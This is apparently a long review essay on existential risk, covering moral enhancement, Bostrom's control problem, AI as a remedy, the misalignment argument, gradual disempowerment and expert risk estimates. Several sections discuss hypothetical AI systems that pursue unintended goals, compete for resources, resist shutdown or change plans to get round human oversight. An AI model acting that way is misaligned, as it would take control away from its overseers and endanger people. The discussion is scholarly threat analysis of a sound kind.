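Persson and Savulescu argue that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. A gunman can kill twenty people in a few minutes, whereas a doctor may need years to save as many. As science advances, small groups and eventually individuals gain the means to kill millions, for instance with biological weapons. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and bring those means within reach sooner, without making these people any less willing to kill. Persson and Savulescu conclude that nobody should pursue cognitive enhancement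 without moral enhancement, and that moral enhancement is the urgent task.

Persson and Savulescu use "moral enhancement" to mean chiefly a stronger disposition to altruism and a stronger sense of justice. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they say that traditional moral education is probably insufficient, so they want research into genetic and other biological methods. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by Carter and Gordon, lists some candidates that writers on the subject have discussed, including the hormone oxytocin, certain antidepressants and the heart drug propranolol. Persson and Savulescu admit that moral enhancement on the scale they want would require significant scientific advances.

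Their worry extends beyond murderers. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* adds dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which arise because most people are too apathetic to change their behavior. Persson and Savulescu thus agree that human limitations are a large part of the problem, but they blame weak motivation more than limited intelligence.

One can question the first step. Carter and Gordon note that the philosopher John Harris cites the campaigns against smallpox and polio as examples of vast benefits. But eradicating smallpox took many thousands of people more than a decade, and a handful might be enough to release it again. The examples show that great benefits are possible, but not that they are as easy to bring about as great harms.

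### The cost of delay

Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objects that Persson and Savulescu seem to want cognitive enhancement put on hold until moral enhancement is perfect. In the meantime, people would die of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, Harris regards cognitive enhancement as the best way to defend ourselves against disaster.

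Persson and Savulescu reply to this kind of objection by giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe. Suppose a ten-year delay causes a million deaths a year. It would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than one in 800. But the same reasoning can favour Harris, because delay could cause more deaths than it prevents if cleverer scientists would have been slightly more likely to stop an equally deadly plague.

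The ethicist Elizabeth Fenton raises a harder problem in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). Moral enhancement depends on scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would speed up. Continuing the research adds to the knowledge that a malevolent few could use, but if researchers stop, they will never find the treatment that is supposed to make everyone safe. *The current debate* calls Persson and Savulescu's defence against Fenton largely successful but says that they left this objection unanswered, and suggests combining the two kinds of enhancement in a single treatment.

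Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), propose a two-stage solution. Researchers who work on moral enhancement would receive cognitive enhancement first, after psychological screening for dangerous traits. Once they had developed a safe and effective moral treatment, anyone who accepted it could also have cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese concede that a dangerous researcher might pass the screening, or that the cognitive treatment might leak to the public early, but think these risks are smaller than those of having no moral enhancement at all.

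Although their plan controls who receives the treatment, other people can still use the science that follows. A cleverer biologist may find and publish an easier way to make a virus, and a person of ordinary intelligence can then follow the instructions. For Persson and Savulescu's argument to work, only the second person has to be malevolent.

### Can anyone separate intelligence from goodness?

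Harris also thinks that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, since people who reason better can better foresee whom they will hurt. Carter and Gordon build on this to argue that it makes no sense to aim for either kind of enhancement without the other.

One argument starts with what it means for a person's mind to flourish. A man might memorize so many sports statistics that he neglects his friends and can't make everyday decisions. He would know more facts than most people, but few would say that his mind was flourishing, because he would lack wisdom. Most writers on wisdom hold that a wicked person cannot be wise, so anyone who really aims to improve minds must aim at something that excludes wickedness. Moral character, in turn, involves emotions, and emotions seem to involve judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, includes thinking that they have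 done wrong.

Persson and Savulescu can accept much of this. They already grant that moral improvement sometimes requires cognitive improvement, but deny that knowing what is right is enough to make a person do it. They could also point out that the treatments people are likely to get will improve memory or concentration, not wisdom. A memory drug would help a terrorist remember more chemistry even if Carter and Gordon refuse to call it a true cognitive enhancement.

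Carter and Gordon's practical advice is stronger than their argument from definitions. They suggest ignoring the labels and asking what each treatment does. Does it make people treat one another better, and in what circumstances? Does it raise the chance that someone will build or use a destructive technology? A pill that improved patience might make people treat one another better without raising that chance, whatever its label.

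### The people who would refuse

A treatment that made people more moral would have to reach nearly everyone to stop the few who want to cause mass death. If one person in 10 million would kill everyone given the chance, there are about 800 such people in a population of 8 billion. Treating a random 99 per cent of humanity would still leave about eight of them. More would remain if treatment were voluntary, because someone who hopes to kill everyone has little reason to take a drug that would remove the wish.

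Harris takes the proposal to imply that moral enhancement must be compulsory for everyone. He objects that people would lose the freedom to do wrong, which he thinks they need to act freely at all. Persson and Savulescu deny that the treatment would interfere with freedom. Whoever is right, compulsion would require an authority that could find and treat everyone on Earth, including people who hide. That authority would need much of the surveillance power that Bostrom considers, along with the power to decide what counts as good, and it might exempt its own members.

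Gordon and Ragonese reject compulsory moral treatment because it would violate people's control over their own bodies. Offering cognitive enhancement only to people who accept moral treatment would attract ambitious people, but it would not reach anyone content to use other people's discoveries.

Getting everyone to take a treatment matters less when the danger comes from widespread apathy. If a treatment made a fifth of voters care more about the distant future, it could change climate policy even if the rest refused it. Persson and Savulescu's proposal therefore seems better suited to these dangers than to the threat of a lone killer, which is what makes their argument urgent.

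### How much better must judgement become?

Simple arithmetic shows when greater intelligence would reduce the danger. Suppose people make *n* dangerous inventions in a century, and each has a chance *q* of being mishandled badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. If the chances are small and independent, the risk for the century is about *n* × *q*. With ten inventions and a 1 per cent chance for each, it is about 10 per cent.

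Now suppose enhancement speeds up science by half, so that there are 15 inventions. If people handle each one as before, the risk rises to about 15 per cent. If better judgement cuts *q* by a fifth, to 0.8 per cent, the risk is about 12 per cent, still higher than before enhancement. The risk falls only if *q* drops by more than a third. If enhancement doubled the number of inventions, *q* would have to fall by more than half.

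The result changes if people will eventually make the same inventions anyway. Bostrom considers the conjecture that people will obtain every important capability that technology makes possible unless they effectively stop doing research. Suppose there are 30 dangerous inventions. People make them over 300 years at the slower pace and 200 at the faster one, but they have to survive all 30 in either case. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *q*)^30, which is about 26 per cent when *q* is 1 per cent and about 21 per cent when it is 0.8 per cent. The modest improvement that raised the risk over a century therefore lowers the risk over the whole series, because the number of inventions is fixed and only *q* changes. A person who cares mostly about people alive today could therefore oppose an enhancement that someone who counts all generations equally would support.

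Both calculations assume that speed has no effect on *q*. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to doubt this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It warns that very rapid progress would force people to make major decisions much faster than their institutions were designed to make them. If legislators need ten years to regulate each invention, they will fall behind when inventions arrive every seven years, however clever the inventors are.

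The value of *q* also depends on the kind of danger. If almost anyone can make the weapon, as with Bostrom's easily made nuclear bombs, a rise in average intelligence might barely reduce *q*. In these terms, Persson and Savulescu argue that *n* rises while *q* hardly changes. Their critics can answer that cleverer scientists would also invent defences, which would lower *q* even if nobody became kinder.

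### More time or more talent

Bostrom discusses cognitive enhancement in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) and says that most of his remarks also apply to non-biological ways of improving individual or collective thinking. He first imagines something that speeds up everything in the world equally. Dangers, defences and political reforms would all arrive sooner, but in the same order and with the same relative timing, so nothing would really change. The effect of enhancement on risk therefore depends on whether it speeds up preparation more than the danger.

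Whether greater collective intelligence would lower the risk depends on what people have to learn. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every war after its invention a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation might be several generations of learning to live in peace, as the countries of the European Union did after fighting one another for centuries. If cleverer people would not learn to live in peace much faster, cognitive enhancement would mainly lead to the weapon being invented sooner.

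He thinks superintelligence poses a different kind of challenge. Its makers face what he calls the control problem, which is how to make sure that a system much more intelligent than they are does what they intend. There has never been an intelligence explosion to learn from, so they need foresight and theory more than experience. He expects exceptional ability to matter more for this work than for building AI, where researchers can make progress by trial and error. Cleverer societies are also more likely to notice the problem in time. He tentatively concludes that cognitive enhancement is desirable as far as this danger is concerned.

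According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book, cognitive enhancement could help people solve the control problem, but it could also be a path to superintelligence. Bostrom adds that research on enhancement might lead to methods for modifying other human traits. A government could misuse such methods, for example by selecting for obedience.

The premise about trial and error looks weaker than it did in 2014. Researchers now learn a good deal about AI misbehavior by testing existing systems, so experience and calendar time may matter more to the control problem than Bostrom thought. His case still holds to the extent that superintelligent systems would fail in ways that weaker ones do not.

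### Genetic enhancement before superintelligence

Some people who fear AI want to postpone superintelligence and raise human intelligence first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, is perhaps the best known of them. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a post on LessWrong, discusses ways to produce many people who are very good at solving difficult problems. It appeals for donors and for young researchers in reproductive biology, stem cells and brain-computer interfaces. The post summarizes the methods in a table and acknowledges that the numbers in it are made up.

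The simplest genetic method is embryo selection. Parents who use in-vitro fertilization have several embryos tested and choose one with a high score based on many genetic differences, each with a tiny statistical association with intelligence. The gain is limited by how much one couple's embryos differ. A more ambitious proposal, iterated embryo selection, would turn cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, repeating this in a laboratory for several generations before any child was born. Nobody has done this with human cells.

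A comment on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that if intelligence helps people survive and have children, evolution should already have made any easy improvement, so the changes that remain must have some other drawback or be out of evolution's reach. Another commenter replies that evolution takes time and may not have finished. Lewontin's warning also applies. A genetic score describes differences within the population studied, so it may predict poorly for a child whose combination of genes lies far outside that population's range.

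Even moderate success would change a society greatly. Another comment suggests that raising average IQ by two standard deviations, or 30 points, would be enough to start a process in which cleverer people find further improvements. If the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to about one in six. These people would have familiar human motives, which is an advantage over an AI system with unknown aims. But some would be ruthless and malevolent, so Persson and Savulescu's argument would apply especially strongly to this group.

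The main difficulty is time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A child conceived today would be about 13 by then. Even if a strong genetic method for raising intelligence were ready now, the first enhanced people could start work on the control problem at age 25, in about 2052, and ten years of laboratory development would move that into the 2060s. Brain-computer interfaces or treatments for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but none that exists today makes healthy people much more intelligent.

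Waiting also carries risk, since other dangers continue in the meantime. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, it adds up to about 2.5 per cent over 25 years. The delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than that.

The plan also depends on people's current ability to coordinate. Governments and companies would have to honour a ban for at least 25 years, even though any of them might gain a great deal by breaking it. If they could do that, they would already have much of the coordination that advocates of enhancement hope to gain, and would need the enhanced generation mainly for the technical work of controlling a superintelligence.

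## Is advanced AI a tool, a remedy or a separate danger?

Some people who doubt humanity's ability to coordinate want advanced AI sooner. One is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he told TIME that he did not expect people to act together quickly enough on climate change. He thought only more technology could solve it, such as new energy sources developed with AI's help. He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry.

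This argument is strong where technology can remove the need for agreement. If fusion or better batteries made clean energy cheaper than coal, people would switch to save money, and nobody would have to enforce a treaty. Hassabis adds that cheap energy would ease other conflicts, because scarcity is a major cause of them. When Perrigo objected that land would still be finite, Hassabis accepted that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that.

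Macías proposes AI as a way out of nuclear danger in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that a financial or ecological crisis may not threaten the species by itself, but it makes war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear. For years he saw hope in trade, in closer links between national elites and in economies where skilled people are worth more than conquered land. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership with personal power, Russia went to war in Ukraine and North Korea built up its arsenal. Macías concluded that human institutions make too many mistakes for a world with nuclear weapons. He thinks an AGI could forecast better than people and propose better political solutions, and that it would have no national interests of its own. He admits that the risks of AGI are serious, but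 wants humanity to accept them and build it quickly.

AI's impartiality is only an assumption. An AI system has whatever aims its training produced, and the government or company that trained it may well have national interests.

Macías also takes the absence of visible aliens as a sign that nuclear war is a greater danger than AI. A nuclear war would silence a civilization, whereas an AI that destroyed its makers would survive them and might spread. Hassabis used similar reasoning at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. Wagner, a commenter on Macías's essay, points out that if such AIs spread at a large fraction of the speed of light, nobody would see them before they arrived. He guesses that the chance of nuclear war is about 0.5 per cent a year, or 15 per cent over thirty years. But he thinks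 AI may be at least as dangerous and is more likely to kill everyone, so he would accept another decade of nuclear risk in return for more research on controlling AI.

### Can an uncoordinated species build the remedy?

If people are too divided to deal with climate change or nuclear weapons, they may also be too divided to build AI safely. Using AI to solve those problems would then depend on the cooperation that people lacked in the first place.

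Hassabis himself gave evidence for this objection. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, an interview at the February 2025 Paris AI summit, he said that rules for AI had to be international and that a race would make the technology harder to keep safe. He saw less cooperation than before and added, "Just look at climate." The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Hassabis treats the failure on climate as a reason to doubt that the world can govern AI, as well as a reason to need it.

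His two views are consistent if AI is easier to govern than the climate, and it may be. Billions of people burn fuel, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they need scarce chips that are very hard to make. Amodei told the World Economic Forum that he would prefer a slower pace, but that his company could not slow down while geopolitical rivals were building the same technology, because an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, the race would come down to "competition between me and Demis", which he was confident they could work out.

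Agreements are easier to reach, and breaches easier to notice, when there are fewer parties. But the nine nuclear states have not managed to give up their weapons. Amodei's plan also depends on the American government forgoing the chip sales, which it was unwilling to do when he spoke, and on China remaining unable to make equivalent chips. The number of builders may grow as well. Hassabis told Perrigo that models anyone can download, such as Llama and DeepSeek, were already not far behind the best private ones. The slowdowns of 2026, described in a later section, were an early test of whether a few companies can restrain themselves.

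The time needed may matter more than the number of parties. Cutting emissions takes decades of effort by nearly every government, whereas AI developers might have to hold back only until somebody finds a reliable way to control superintelligence. If finding one takes fifty years, holding back largely loses its advantage over climate policy.

The remedy argument is also stronger for modest remedies. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules but cannot run a government or a power station. If specialized systems like it can find a better battery, they can deliver much of what Hassabis wants for the climate without a general intelligence. He told the World Economic Forum that the industry should do more work of this kind. This does not support Macías's argument, because only a very powerful and widely trusted system could take over the work of governments. Such a system would be among the most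 dangerous to get wrong. More modest aids might help people reason and reach agreement, and researchers have begun to test some.

### How AI differs from earlier tools

In *War and Technology*, Roland writes that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), thinks this still holds for AI. The image fits a bomb, which does not choose its target, better than an AI agent, which selects each step after observing the result of the last. A person may set the agent's task without choosing, or even knowing, the actions that follow.

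Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. A thermostat responds to its surroundings, engineers automated some kinds of planning long ago, and people have always been able to copy software. They think AI differs in how it combines these features. One general system can write, plan and operate other software, and its owners can run many copies without training each one separately, whereas a medical school must train every doctor. If the copies share a weakness, many organizations may suffer the same failure. AI can also help to develop AI. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improved some of the components that engineers use to train AI models, though Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this falls well short of a system that keeps redesigning itself unaided.

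They also distinguish a model's abilities from what its owners allow it to do. A model with permission only to read a database cannot alter it directly, however capable it is, though it might mislead someone who can. Human decisions about access therefore matter a great deal, as they do with older tools. But an AI system could also cause a catastrophe that nobody chose, by competently pursuing an aim that nobody meant to give it. A nuclear reactor can also melt down without anyone wishing it, but an AI system, unlike a reactor, could change its plans to get round people trying to shut it down.

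### The misalignment argument

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne state the argument in two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The first premise fails if scientific obstacles stop progress or if humanity bans the research. The second fails if powerful systems have no goal that leads them to destroy us, or if people can reliably detect and disable those that do. Any one of these four conditions is enough to defeat the argument.

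The argument that AI will become very powerful rests partly on its steady improvement as developers use more computing power, and partly on the prospect that AI will speed up its own development. Cappelen and colleagues add that even without superintelligence, millions of systems with roughly human ability might be enough to create the danger if people put them in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy. Sceptics answer that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, that larger language models may never plan well, and that developers may run out of human writing to train them on. Those obstacles could delay dangerous AI by decades, which is a short time on the scale of thousands of years that Cappelen and colleagues consider.

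In the magazine Noema in 2023, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, but thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. They argued that intelligence does not determine which species wipes out another. In the late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity. Only a fully automated economy would end that dependence, and each large step towards one would give people a chance to intervene.

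The Devonian example is less reassuring than it looks, because the plants did their damage without hostility, as a side effect of growing, and people who worry about misalignment fear something similar from AI. AI's dependence on people protects them only while it lasts, and companies have a strong incentive to automate the work that creates it. AI may already be passing some of the checkpoints. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes agents that carry out longer sequences of actions with less oversight, though they remain unreliable at complex tasks.

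Governments could ban dangerous AI research. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they will, because each developer stands to gain enormously while the risk falls on everyone. An accident might change that, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But a small accident may not persuade anyone, and a very large one is less likely to happen. Polluted air kills about 7 million people a year, yet governments have not banned the machines that pollute it. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that public debate could lead to a ban on AI without any accident, and point to the end of chattel slavery as a precedent.

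People disagree most about whether the goals of powerful AI would conflict with human ones. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but developers can't use it to give the system a goal of their choosing. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugary food supplied energy, yet people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. A superintelligence might similarly pursue a goal that matched its makers' wishes only during training, and people would die because it would use the resources they need to live for something else.

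Cappelen and colleagues point out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A system with a harmless goal might therefore compete with people for energy or resist shutdown. For humanity to survive, an AI would only need to be indifferent to people. But if an indifferent system left the Earth and ignored us, its makers would build another that was more useful to them.

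Richards and colleagues expect cooperation instead, since many species evolve to benefit one another. Sienicki and Sienicki make a narrower objection. They argue that whether a system gains from extra resources or from avoiding shutdown depends on its objective and the limits around it, so a capable AI would not necessarily seek power. Hassabis told Perrigo that nobody knows enough to put a figure on the risk, and that control might turn out to be easier than people expected. These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is certain, but weaker reasons to expect safety, because nobody has shown how to verify the aims of a system cleverer than its testers.

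The remaining protection is to catch a misaligned system and switch it off. Cappelen and colleagues reply that more powerful systems require more reliable oversight, and that each success would encourage developers to build something more powerful still. Even a small yearly chance of failure would add up over centuries, like any other state risk. A failure might not be fatal, and people may learn from a small one how to prevent a larger one. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure with a superintelligence would be fatal. They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot reach to repair once it has left.

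### Would a wise and united humanity still face the danger?

If humanity were wise, patient and united, with no rival states or companies and nobody who wished to do harm, it would have little to fear from nuclear war, because nobody would have an enemy to attack. But it would know no more than we do about how to give a superintelligence the intended aims, or how to check that it had them. It would still have to solve that technical problem, just as it would still have to discover how to cure cancer.

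But a humanity like that would not build a superintelligence before solving the problem. Hassabis told the World Economic Forum he was sure the best minds could solve it if they had enough time and worked together, but that rival projects racing each other would find it much harder. Amodei also thought people could deal with the risk if they cooperated. Both men run companies building the technology, so they have an interest in believing this. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is far beyond present methods and that even the most careful builder would fail. They call for an international halt, which a united humanity could keep up for as long as it needed.

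Even a well-coordinated world might make an honest mistake. Its researchers could find that a safety method works on weaker systems, then discover that it fails on a superintelligence only after they have built one. This would be a Type-0 vulnerability in Bostrom's terms. Patience would reduce the risk, but the world could remove it only by giving up superintelligence.

The missing knowledge may reflect a hard problem rather than a lasting weakness in how people know, care or act together. Someone who blames human limitations could still count it as one. But if every gap in knowledge were a human limitation, no technology could be dangerous in its own right, and there would be no real disagreement about what to blame.

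Misaligned AI is therefore more of a technological danger than nuclear war is. Perfect coordination would be enough to make nuclear weapons harmless. With superintelligence, it would give people time to work on alignment, but they would still have to find a solution or do without the technology.

### Knowledge that anyone could use

The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks the argument about rogue AI distracts people from the main danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, whether people or machines. Even perfectly aligned systems would make science much faster, and science might uncover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity. Bostrom would call such a technology a black ball.

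Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it create a pandemic. A well-aligned system would refuse, but armed forces and some groups that release free software will not accept limits on what their systems can discover, and people can often remove the limits from a model they have downloaded. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Some cults do want an apocalypse. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attracted more than 10,000 recruits. A historian whom Nielsen quotes says that police found enough of the nerve gas sarin to kill over 4 million people, though the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence most of them have lacked.

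Nielsen thinks that useful knowledge and dangerous knowledge are often inseparable. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and much of modern medicine, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Researchers can test an AI system's understanding of nature against nature, but people have to agree on which truths it should withhold, and they will keep disagreeing. He concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than restricted ones. He also thinks that alignment research can do harm, because it makes AI easier to sell and so brings superintelligence closer. In his view, enhancing human minds would not help either, for much the same reason that Persson and Savulescu give. He would put more effort into defences and into institutions that stop dangerous technologies from spreading, which companies have little incentive to provide.

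A commenter on Nielsen's essay suggests aligning superintelligence to a principle, such as never developing a technology that human institutions cannot keep up with. Scientists foresaw the danger of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, before anyone could make them, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers too. But the principle would restrain only the systems that follow it, and a rival's system might not. The same commenter notes that an AI that ran enough of the world's robots and infrastructure could kill everyone without any cheap new weapon. Solving the problem of dangerous knowledge would therefore not solve misalignment.

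Another commenter argues that defences only delay the danger, and that an aligned superintelligence would protect people better than any human institution could. But it would have to take over from existing governments, which the commenter expects to resist.

Whether alignment research does more harm than good depends on how quickly companies would build superintelligence without it. If they would build it almost as quickly, the research reduces one of the dangers and brings superintelligence only slightly closer. But if customers would refuse to buy systems they could not trust, the research may bring superintelligence years closer.

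The danger Nielsen describes also depends more on human motives than misalignment does. If nobody wanted to kill or dominate others, dangerous knowledge could still cause accidents, but nobody would turn it into a weapon. If a few people still wanted to commit mass murder, even a well-governed world would have to restrict access to the most powerful systems, as governments now restrict access to plutonium.

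### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden machine takeover nor a murderous cult. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people to function. Wages and other pay for labour make up about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, institutions would need people less and have less reason to treat them well.

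Governments funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can focus more on the elites and soldiers who keep them in power. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might do the same. It could also automate its army and police, and would then no longer have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

Each step in handing decisions to AI might look sensible. A company that kept slower human managers could lose customers to a competitor that used AI, and a country that kept human commanders might fear losing a war. Some remedies would replace one problem with another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people might live comfortably, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have little say in how their societies develop. In the worse one, AI-run businesses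 outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not prevent this, because competition could still push owners to hand over more decisions to systems that did exactly what they asked.

Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis replied that democracy has problems and that something better might replace it, but he did not explain how people who had lost their bargaining power would get it.

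Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition. In their account every feedback loop makes matters worse, but in the past people have organized against new technologies and changed how others used them. People also act on what they expect. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

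Jedlička is right that present trends need not continue, and he gives reasons to expect a conflict, but he gives no reason to expect that ordinary people would win it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and expect it to weaken as people lose economic influence and governments use AI to predict and prevent unrest. If they are right, people would have to resist while institutions still needed them.

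A united humanity would be in much less danger of gradual disempowerment than of misalignment, because competition between companies and between states drives most of that disempowerment. It could keep people in charge and accept slower growth. Today, a country that did this alone might fall behind the others, so Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI will work only with international coordination. But even a united humanity might give up control for convenience, by leaving one decision after another to systems that seemed to decide better.

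## Risk estimates and models of when to build AI

An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe does not show how likely one is, or whether waiting would be safer than building. Whether waiting is safer also depends on the other dangers people would face in the meantime. Evidence about natural hazards goes back hundreds of thousands of years, but estimates of nearly all other risks rely mostly on expert judgement.

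### The survival record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They assumed the chance stays constant, as it roughly does for many groups of animals in the fossil record, so if it is *μ* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*). At 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the real figure is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have about one chance in ten, so the real figure is probably below that too.

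The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. If earlier human species ran the same risks as ours, the second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. They also cover hazards that nobody has identified, because our ancestors survived those as well as known hazards such as asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars.

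However, if humanity had died out after 10,000 years, nobody would be here to make this calculation, so our long survival might reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past.

In the simplest model, the ability arrives by chance in a single step. Suppose this would take a million years on average, but a species typically dies out within a thousand. Nearly all of the few species that developed the ability would have done so unusually early, after only about a thousand years of history. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still good evidence of a low risk. In this model, survivor bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, however slowly the ability tends to arrive.

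The result changes if the ability always takes a fixed time to develop. If science needed exactly 200,000 years, every species that had it would find that it had survived at least that long, however high the risk had been. The other two models, in which the ability becomes more likely over time or needs several steps, come close to this only at extreme settings. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Evidence that does not depend on the existence of scientists also fits the ceilings on risk. For example, *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and an asteroid at least 5 kilometres wide strikes only about once in 6 million years.

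The ceiling also applies to any extinction risk from human limitations, because the species survived its own behaviour as well as natural hazards. Early people presumably had much the same weaknesses as we do, so people with our limitations ran very little risk of extinction before modern technology. They could still do great harm, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. But a reckless band of hunters had no means of killing everyone else. As in the worked example, a comparison over time cannot show that human limitations are harmless now.

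The ceilings on natural risk do not apply to dangers that have grown. A disease that would once have died out in one valley can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid's impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly compare natural risk with the risk from nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, his lower figure gives a risk of about 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the most cautious ceiling. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is right, and the researchers acknowledge that estimates of human-caused risk rely far more on speculation than estimates of natural risk.

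### What experts have estimated

Ord gave the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his personal judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
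| Other human-caused risks, such as permanent tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

In this table, human-caused risk is more than a thousand times natural risk, and AI accounts for over half the total. Ord says each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests the uncertainty is wider, and that some of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also calls the AI entry ambiguous, because "unaligned AI" might mean only systems that pursue their own aims, or might include systems that obey a malicious owner.

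In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people with different views debated estimates of existential risk. Participants included specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events over a year or two. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate hardly brought the groups' estimates closer together.

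The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT, when the public had seen little of modern AI. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. This error gives some reason to distrust the lower risk estimates, though the forecasters may have misjudged the speed of AI progress without misjudging its danger.

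A more recent survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), covers only AI. They questioned 2,778 people who had published AI research. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad, so the median answer was at least 10 per cent under one wording and lower under another. Many respondents had probably not thought the question through, since the answers varied with the wording.

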